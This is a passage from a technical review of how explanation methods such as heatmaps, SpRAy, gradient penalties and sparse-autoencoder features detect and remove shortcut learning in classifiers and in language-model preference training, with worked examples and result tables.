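3. It shows the most typical prototype (or the most isolated outlier) first. After that it always shows the explanation with the largest total distance from those already shown, until the analyst has seen enough.

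A prototype represents many similar explanations, so a reader can study it instead of reading them all. An outlier may point to a wrong label or a faulty feature. For malicious PDF files, JavaScript elements ranked highest in the first prototype and form fields in the second. Time zones and mismatched modification dates ranked highest in the first two outliers.

The third step can waste the analyst's time on near-duplicates. Suppose four explanations lie on a line at −1, 0, 5 and 11, and PROF starts at 0. It moves to 11 and then to −1, which nearly repeats 0, because the distances from −1 to the first two add up to 13, while those from 5 add up to only 11. The standard version of this traversal picks the point whose nearest already-shown point is farthest away, so it would pick 5.

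A bigger problem is that Warnecke's case studies don't test whether PROF finds anything new. He discusses odd features that he and his colleagues had already named in 2020, and for DAMD he chose the apps by malware family instead of using the scheme. He did not plant an artifact to see whether the scheme would reveal it, or compare the scheme's choices with a random sample.

If an artifact appears in one explanation in ten, a random sample of 30 explanations has a 96% chance of including at least one example, which leaves little room for a selection scheme to do better. If it appears in only one in a thousand, the chance falls to 3%, and a good selection scheme could improve it substantially.

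### The horse and the aeroplane

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead grouped similar explanations in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Their method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for each image with LRP, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them. Each cluster should correspond to one way the model reaches its answer.

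Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the mathematics. The similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ can be

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. SpRAy collects these values in a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If four heatmaps form two identical pairs with no similarity between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters.

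Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. For pictures of horses, one classifier's heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". SpRAy sorted the horse pictures into four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; source tags in portrait pictures; and source tags in landscape pictures.

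This is a real discovery of an artifact that had gone unnoticed in a popular benchmark. The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, although the discovery is often told as a story about deep learning. The deep network relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. The researchers had seen the tag in individual heatmaps, so the discovery didn't depend on clustering. With tags in a fifth of the pictures, 20 random heatmaps would include at least one tagged picture 99% of the time.

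Their aeroplane example is better evidence for SpRAy, because the method found an artifact that nobody had suspected. The deep network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but SpRAy then revealed it as a separate cluster. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

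### A harder test of clustering

SpRAy originally relied on the jump in the eigenvalues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended it by plotting the heatmaps in two dimensions, so people could look for clusters by eye. Delzer and Bender tested this version on networks trained with known artifacts.

The experiments used nine dataset versions, eight of them with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric versions, the artifact matched the label in 98% of the images. In the asymmetric versions, half of one class had the artifact but only 2% of the other did. Each rare combination of label and artifact therefore had ten images. The ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger, and its correlation between label and artifact occurred naturally. The table gives each network's accuracy averaged over the combinations, and the share of images that SpRAy correctly assigned to the rare ones.

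| Dataset | Artifact | Network's accuracy | Correct in SpRAy's rare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | background brightness | 51.1% | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | background brightness | 68.1% | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 20% and 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | opacity of a watermark | 59.4% | no usable groups |
| Blond hair, symmetric | gender | 72.7% | no usable groups |
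| Blond hair, asymmetric | gender | 76.2% | no usable groups |
| Tumour tissue, symmetric | colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 55.3% | 73% in one class, none in the other |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric | colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 75.4% | 82% |
| Follicles | size | 72.5% | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy failed to give a full set of usable groups for four of the nine. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which version of the smiling dataset it failed on. The failures with gender might partly reflect a weaker shortcut, since those networks kept much of their accuracy. A weaker shortcut can't explain the failure on the symmetric tumour dataset, where the network did little better than guessing once the colour cast no longer matched the label.

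Delzer and Bender also doubt that someone who did not know about the artifact could have achieved these successes. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings and layers of the network.

Supporters of SpRAy can reply that ten examples are very few, and that an analyst can become suspicious with less accurate labels than Delzer and Bender wanted for correcting a network. In the worst group in the table, SpRAy picked out 30 pictures, of which six (20%) were right. That is poor labelling, but SpRAy found six of the ten pictures it should have found, and a random choice from that class would have been right only 2% of the time.

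SpRAy also found artifacts that nobody had planted. In the symmetric tumour dataset, it grouped images with a black bar across them, and by chance the bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In the hair dataset, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these clusters as distractions from the artifacts they were looking for, but the clusters would be useful leads for an analyst with no particular artifact in mind. Nobody checked whether changing the bar or the background changed the networks' answers. An analyst who stopped after finding the bar would have missed the colour cast, which did far more damage.

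### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first followed the usual design, with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single US hospital, so any difference between these sources was also a difference between positive and negative images. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images, all from one region of Spain.

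Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on the other. Those trained on the first lost half their predictive performance on the second. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did networks tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The researchers then computed heatmaps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the outline of the heart. As a second kind of explanation, they trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed the letters and altered the borders.

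Editing the images confirmed two of these leads. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds, so the network was also using the patient's position.

The test on a second dataset showed researchers that something was wrong, and they used the explanations to identify particular artifacts. Earlier work on pneumonia had already made text on X-rays an obvious thing to check, so the position of the shoulders is a better example of something they noticed because of the heatmaps.

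DeGrave and colleagues also argue that explanations are useful even when builders can test on outside data, because some shortcuts work in both the training data and the outside data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network relying on it would keep part of its score in the outside test. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in either dataset, which would help if one sex had more positive tests.

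The argument is sound, but heatmaps may not help much with the second example. Evidence of a patient's sex is spread across the chest, so a heatmap of a network that used it could look much like one of a network that used the lungs. SpRAy's failures with gender in photographs of faces also suggest this. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but while they showed that networks can recognise sex, they did not show that the COVID-19 networks did so.

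Another way to look for such diffuse cues is to train a model for each one. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this for image sharpness and contrast. Both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method requires no heatmaps, but it can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

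Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, extended the search to image models trained without labels. They used explanation methods designed for such models and found widespread shortcuts, with examples from medical images and industrial inspection. Developers often build several systems on one such model, and all of them can inherit its shortcuts.

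### Planted artifacts

Published discoveries don't show how often explanations miss an artifact. Measuring that requires models with artifacts known to the researchers but not to the users. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created such models by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

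To confirm that a model relied on the artifact, the researchers added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as reliant if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class with the artifact. For normal models, fewer than 10% switched.

The researchers compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives results for the tag in hand X-rays, where an ideal heatmap highlights only the tag.

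| Method | Reliant model, tagged image: similarity to the ideal heatmap | Normal model, tagged image: similarity to the same heatmap | Untagged image: similarity between the two models' heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backprop passes only positive signals back through the network. All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they also highlighted it, somewhat less clearly, when the model did not. For dog breeds, gradients matched the ideal heatmap better for the normal model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model relied on it. None of the methods reliably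 revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

The last column is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that heatmaps of untagged images give no warning, but by their own rule of thumb, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods. The study did not compare two separately trained normal models, whose heatmaps might differ just as much. An analyst would also rarely have a normal model to compare with.

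#### What people noticed

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some participants about possible artifacts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
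|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has defined with examples. Only participants who had both the warning and these scores rejected the model that relied on the artifact, with a median of 2. This method cannot find an artifact that nobody has named, because a user must first define it as a concept.

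Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for participants without the warning, but the table supports a slightly more favourable reading. Without explanations, these participants gave both models a median rating of 4. With heatmaps or concept scores, they gave the normal model a 4 and the reliant one a 3. The explanations seem to have made them hesitate, although nobody would decide against installing a model because its median rating was in the middle of the scale.

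Security researchers have rarely tested explanations with users. Nadeem and colleagues found such tests in only 14% of the cases they reviewed. In their tutorial on debugging an attack detector, some explanations help the designer, but others could lead to a wrong conclusion.

#### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to the planted-artifact study, first criticising its similarity measure. In their own simple test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known artifact, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

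They then replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple images of geometric shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, then judged whether each of the other 60 networks relied on the artifact, seeing one explanation at a time. Guessing would be right half the time. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on three-dimensional ones.

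Its accuracy was 59% to 69% on flat shapes and above 98% on three-dimensional ones, even for images from other classes that did not contain the artifact. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown artifacts, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

The classifier had trained on explanations from 140 networks, half of which relied on the artifact it was supposed to detect. The artifact was therefore unknown only in a limited sense, since someone had to know about it to create those networks. The classifier may also have learned some general difference between the two sets of networks, such as noisier heatmaps. A harder test would be to train it on networks that rely on a square or a stripe and try it on networks that rely on a different artifact. If it still worked, it could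 warn builders that something was wrong, though they would have to find out what.

### Limits that better selection can't remove

A heatmap can also look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned parameters of image networks with random ones. This erased what the networks had learned, so a heatmap that explained their decisions should have changed completely. Gradients changed, but heatmaps from Guided Backprop hardly did, and mostly traced the edges in the picture. A text tag has many sharp edges, which may be why Guided Backprop matched the planted tag so well in the later study. Edge tracing may also explain why it produced the highest false-alarm score for hand X-rays.

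Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that this test rules out certain methods, not explanations in general, and that some similarity should be expected because even a random network responds to strong edges. The check takes little effort, and an analyst can run it on a model before relying on its heatmaps. But passing it does not show that a method is reliable, since gradients passed and still highlighted tags that normal models ignored.

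Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores from some methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result holds if the models can be reasonably complex, as most neural networks are. It applies to methods whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of the separate scores.

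Three functions of a single feature show how this can happen:

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

f₃(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

All three functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the feature must receive a relevance of 1 for each function. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises f₁, leaves f₂ unchanged and lowers f₃. The relevance score correctly describes the change from the baseline, but does not show in which direction a further change in x would move the output.

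The theorem describes what can happen, not what usually happens in trained networks. The example cannot arise with features that can only be 0 or 1, such as app permissions, although interactions between such features cause similar trouble. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then querying it repeatedly. This is good advice for testing a suspicion but less useful for finding an artifact nobody suspects, because the analyst doesn't know which feature to vary.

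Explanations can also be manipulated, so they are weaker evidence when someone has a motive to hide what a model does.

### Explanations that miss the vulnerable lines

In vulnerability detection, researchers often know which lines contain the flaw, so they can check whether an explanation points there. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on seven detectors, including VulDeePecker, in *Beyond Fidelity* (2024). They measured fidelity, which is meant to capture how accurately an explanation reflects the detector's decision. They also measured the share of relevant lines that the explanation included, counting lines that trigger a flaw separately from lines that a repair changes.

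None of the ten methods located flaws well, and high fidelity did not ensure that an explanation covered the right lines. For one combination of method and detector on the SARD test programs, fidelity was between 74% and 92%, but the explanations covered 7% to 64% of the triggering lines and 18% to 66% of the repaired ones.

This is a failure for a programmer who wants to know where to make a repair, but it could be a success for someone looking for artifacts. If a detector relies on something other than the flaw, an accurate explanation should point away from the vulnerable lines. Cheng and colleagues blame both the explanation methods and the detectors, and they have separate evidence against the detectors. When they repaired some of the flaws by hand, the detectors still classified much of the repaired code as vulnerable, though they raised fewer false alarms on the original developers'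 repairs. The detectors had apparently learned what repairs in the dataset looked like, not what makes code safe. The researchers also identified an irrelevant text feature that could trigger false alarms.

The line test cannot show how many of the errors come from the detectors and how many from the explanation methods, because nobody knows which lines the detectors used. Researchers could measure how often the explanation methods fail by repeating the test with a detector verified to rely on the vulnerable lines, as Adebayo and colleagues verified reliance on their tags.

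## Using explanations during training

Warnecke and colleagues wanted to use explanations to keep learning focused on the intended task, but they only inspected finished detectors and did not use the explanations in training. Other researchers have used explanations to correct models by collecting better data after reading them, adding a penalty on the explanations to the training loss, or removing the artifact from what the model had learned. All three methods require a person to decide what is irrelevant to the task.

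### Collecting new data after each explanation

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues used explanations to decide which network traffic to record next (*In Search of netUnicorn*, 2023). They trained four models to recognise brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another on a web server. The training traffic came from a campus network in Santa Barbara, where more than 40 small computers sent both attacks and ordinary requests. The test traffic came from machines at three cloud providers. The group's data-collection software, netUnicorn, let them repeat the experiment with little new code. The first version took 80 lines, and the two revisions added 10 and 20.

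1. On the first campus recordings all four models had an F1 score of 1.0, but on the cloud traffic they scored 0.56 to 0.66, mostly because of false alarms. Trustee's decision tree showed that they relied almost entirely on whether the time to live was 63 or less. LIME and SHAP also ranked this number first for each of 100 connections. The researchers then looked at the network itself. Its structure is flat, so nearly all the computers that sent harmless requests had the same time to live, and the models took any other value as a sign of an attack.
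2. The researchers recorded new traffic from a more varied mix of computers. The tree now split on the TCP window size in the server's first packet to the client. An overloaded server may announce a different window, so this number has some connection with an attack, but the researchers thought the connection too weak to decide the answer.
3. They changed the attack program to open a separate connection for every password, which slowed it down, and added more harmless traffic of more kinds. The tree's main questions now concerned the size of packets and how much it varied, which the researchers considered reasonable signs of repeated login attempts.

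The table gives the F1 scores, with the campus score first and the cloud score second.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (simple neural network) | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.93 |

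The repair lowered scores on the campus data by 3 to 12 points and raised them elsewhere by 29 to 38 points. It required knowing what normally determines a packet's time to live and how the campus network is laid out, which the explanations did not show. It also required control over the source of the data, which developers who download a finished dataset don't have.

A model can't pass this procedure by changing only its explanation, because the explanation is not part of the loss. But it can start relying on another artifact, as all four did in the second round. Some reliance on the attack program apparently remained even after the third round. When Beltiukov and colleagues replaced the program, Patator, with Hydra, the average F1 score was only 0.84, because the models missed attacks. Training on traffic from both programs raised it to 0.93. Trustee's tree had shown no obvious shortcut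 before this test.

The researchers also tried repairs that took less work. Doubling the original data without changing how they collected it left the cloud scores at 0.51 to 0.57. Deleting the window size from the second round's data gave the two neural networks scores of 0.91 and 0.89, close to the final scores, but left the tree-based models at 0.58 and 0.63. These comparisons suggest that collecting different data helps more than collecting more of the same. They don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody tried varying the traffic without consulting a tree. The researchers also concluded that the window size was a shortcut partly because the cloud scores were low, so the cloud traffic was not an independent test of the repair.

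### Penalising the explanation

When new data is out of reach, builders can instead tell the network which features to ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put this instruction into the loss. A person fills in a mask A, in which Aₙ,d is 1 if feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

loss = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ · log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d ( Aₙ,d · ∂/∂xₙ,d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

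The first term is the ordinary prediction error, cross-entropy, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The second term is the explanation penalty. It adds up the log probabilities over the classes and squares the rate at which this sum changes with each feature, counting only marked features. The third term, weight decay, penalizes large values of any parameter θᵢ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

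Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features instead of rewarding gradients on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be. It can rightly be close to zero for inputs far from the decision boundary.

The main demonstration used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The square's shade was 255 − 25 · digit in the training images, which revealed the digit, but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty applied and the squares marked as irrelevant, the network got 96% of the test images right, the same as it did on ordinary digits without squares.

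Masks take work to make, but the network may not need many. In a second experiment, on tiny coloured images, two rules predicted the label perfectly, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Without masks, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made them learn the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

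#### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The two-cue intrusion detector shows why λ₁ is hard to set. The gradient of its log-odds with respect to the address is the address's weight, so a simplified version of the penalty adds λ · (weight of the address)² to the average cross-entropy. The table lists the weights that minimise this loss.

| λ | Weight of address | Weight of behaviour | Held-out test | Random addresses |
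|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.89 | 2.20 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1.69 | 1.48 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 90% | 90% |
| very large | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

At λ = 0.02, the address has lost more than half its weight, but no decisions change because it still outweighs the behaviour whenever the two conflict. A slightly stronger penalty reverses the decision in every such conflict. Someone who chose λ by the held-out score would pick one of the first two rows and keep the shortcut.

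Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁, the weight on the explanation penalty, until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. In their digit experiment, the result held up when λ₁ was off by a factor of ten. If λ₁ is far too high, the penalty outweighs the prediction error and the network does no better than guessing.

Another variant is meant for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. It trains a network, automatically marks the features with the largest gradients, trains a second network that must avoid them, and repeats the process. On the digits with grey squares, the second network regained normal accuracy. An expert still has to choose among the networks, and one of the later ones partly relied on the squares again.

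### Corrections from a user

In explanatory interactive learning, a person supplies the masks during training instead of beforehand. The model labels an example and explains its answer, the person corrects the label or the explanation, and training continues with the correction. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods of using such corrections.

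Teso and Kersting's method adds counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the marked region altered so that it no longer predicts the label. Three other methods keep the form of Ross and colleagues' loss but apply its penalty to a different kind of explanation. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. Rieger and colleagues (2020) use contextual decomposition, which separates the contribution of a chosen group of features from the rest. The third uses influence functions, which require second derivatives and a lot of computation. HINT rewards attention to the right region instead of penalising attention to the wrong one.

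Friedrich and colleagues tested all of these methods on pictures of digits and clothing with added squares, and on photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | not available |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty (Ross) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
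| Grad-CAM penalty (Schramowski) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition penalty (Rieger) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples (Teso and Kersting) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On the artificial squares, most methods regained much or all of the lost accuracy. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrections, considerably fewer than counterexamples did. Four of the six methods also repaired networks that had already been learning the shortcut for 50 rounds. None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin images, the only natural photographs in the comparison.

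The researchers then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones, which should not help a method that learns from the user. The gradient penalty gained 3.3 points on the digits and counterexamples gained 0.3, but contextual decomposition gained 17.8, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. Its improvement therefore depended very little on whether the masks were correct. The influence-function method lost 22.1 points, so a careless user could make a model worse with it.

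On the digits, incomplete masks worked nearly as well as complete ones for four of the six methods. The gain fell from 18.5 points to 9.5 with the Grad-CAM penalty and from 20 to 6.7 with counterexamples. Counterexamples helped less because copies with only part of the square altered still contained enough of it for the network to use.

### Whether the model still relies on the artifact

A penalty on a network's explanations might change the explanations without stopping the network from relying on the artifact. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* makes this objection, citing evidence that people can manipulate a network to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same.

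A function of one feature shows how this could happen with plain gradients:

g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

The function 3x² − 2x³ rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so its output depends entirely on x. Its derivative, 6x − 6x², is zero at both ends. If x is a yes-or-no property of an app, such as those Drebin+ uses, it is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the gradient penalty on x is zero for every example. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would still give x a relevance of 1 when the property is present. Penalising that explanation would prevent a network from avoiding the penalty in this particular way, but it would require many more gradient computations per example.

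Ross and colleagues' network did not rely heavily on the squares, since its accuracy returned to normal on digits with random squares. In another experiment, they joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours and marked the flower features as irrelevant. Deleting those features from the test data hardly changed the accuracy of the network trained with the penalty, but it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. Both tests measure reliance by changing the data, so they don't depend on the penalised explanation.

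Friedrich and colleagues compared different explanations of the same networks. Their wrong-reasons score measures how much of the artifact's area an explanation highlights, so a lower score is better.

| Images and training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Digits, gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Digits, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
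| Skin lesions, ordinary | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Skin lesions, Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Skin lesions, contextual decomposition penalty | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |

On the digits, each penalty nearly eliminated the artifact from the explanation it acted on and roughly halved its score in LIME's explanation. LIME's remaining score probably exaggerates how much the networks still relied on the artifact, since test accuracy was back to normal.

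The results on skin images are harder to judge. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced its own score from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues count the improved explanations as a success that accuracy does not reveal. But the result would look the same if the penalty had changed little except the explanation. The scores for the other two explanation methods also fell, which is some evidence that the Grad-CAM penalty did more than that. With the contextual decomposition penalty, however, LIME's score rose. A better test than another heatmap would be to paste a coloured patch onto skin images that lack one and count how many of the model's answers change.

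Even a successful penalty on one artifact leaves the others in place. After the researchers penalised the coloured patches, they noticed from the heatmaps that dark corners in the photographs were another possible shortcut. Repeating the loop can reveal such shortcuts, provided that somebody keeps checking the heatmaps.

### Removing the artifact from a trained model

The third approach uses the explanation to locate the artifact inside the model instead of including the explanation in the loss. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* calls its version class artifact compensation. The method clusters heatmaps to find a candidate artifact, and a person confirms which images contain it. One variant then adds the artifact to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artifact no longer predicts the label.

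The other variant needs no further training. A linear classifier finds the direction v, of length 1, that best separates images with the artifact from images without it in one layer's activations (the numbers that the layer passes on). A new step after that layer replaces each activation vector a with

h(a) = a − v · (v·a − v·z)

where z is the average activation of images without the artifact. Every image then has the same value along v, so later layers can't use anything encoded only in that direction.

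The result depends on finding the right direction. Suppose the two-cue detector's activations are its cues, each +1 or −1, with an average of zero. If v = (1, 0), the step removes the address and the detector follows the behaviour. But the cues usually agree, so a poorly chosen set of examples could give v = (0.8, 0.6). For a connection whose address points to an attack and whose behaviour does not, the activations (1, −1) become (0.84, −1.12). With the original weights, the log-odds are still +0.80, so the address still decides. When both cues point to an attack, (1, 1) becomes (−0.12, 0.16) and the log-odds fall to −0.11, so the detector gets wrong a case it used to get right.

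The paper tested the first variant on digits where the images of one class sometimes had a distinctive colour. When every test image had that colour, the accuracy of some networks fell from about 99% to 10%. Further training with the colour in all classes restored it almost completely. On ImageNet the results were mixed. When every test image had a jigsaw pattern added, the retrained network kept about 50% accuracy, while an ordinary network's accuracy collapsed. Retraining made almost no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks. Neither repair visibly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

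Some of the strongest ImageNet results come from a partly circular test, in which the researchers simulated the artifact by adding the direction v and then measured how well their method removed v. They acknowledge that this test cannot show whether v represents the actual artifact, so they also checked heatmaps, one of which showed a failure. All the stole pictures with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. An edit in a late layer removed relevance mainly from the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

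#### Features of a language model

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SHIFT, which uses sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something people can name. SHIFT estimates how much each feature affects a classifier's answers. A person then reads what the influential features respond to, and SHIFT sets to zero the ones that person considers irrelevant.

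The researchers applied SHIFT to a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses and is built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, gender matched the profession in every case. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where gender carries no information about profession. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the second column. The last column gives accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handled worst.

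| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used such data. The gender column also answers the objection about explanations, because it is based on the classifier's answers to new examples rather than on relevance scores, and those answers stopped tracking gender.

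Gender is an easy case for people to judge because they already know that it should not determine a profession. A security analyst would find it harder to decide whether a feature that responds to certain packet sizes is an artifact. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a person can't inspect an artifact in this remainder.

### Preference data in 2026

Language models go through a later stage of training in which they learn to prefer some answers to others. Each example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. If the chosen answers happen to contain more bold text, the model may learn to use bold text everywhere. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoder features to look for such differences before training. Their starting point is the standard formula for the best model under a reward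 r:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and β limits how far training may move the model from π₀. Suppose the original model writes bold text in 20% of its answers, β is 0.5, and bold text accidentally earns an extra reward of 1. By the formula, training then raises the share to 65%. Bhalla and colleagues' most direct correction, reward shaping, subtracts λ · s(x, y) from the reward, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept. If s is 1 for bold text, λ = 1 brings the share back to 20%, while λ = 1.5 overshoots to 8%.

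In a test on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, differences found in the data predicted well which groups of features would become more common after training (R² = 0.9). The prediction was weaker for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). The search also found examples that taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and models did become less resistant to such requests after training. Reward shaping made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse more harmful requests, and the models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from training.

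Other corrections spread further than intended. Reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emoji, usually reduced the others too. The researchers also tried to prevent invented web links, questionable fan fiction, knowledge of test questions, and flattery in answers about physics. The best method lowered all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. Training still increased questionable fan fiction even after a filter removed the examples it could detect, perhaps because related examples remained.

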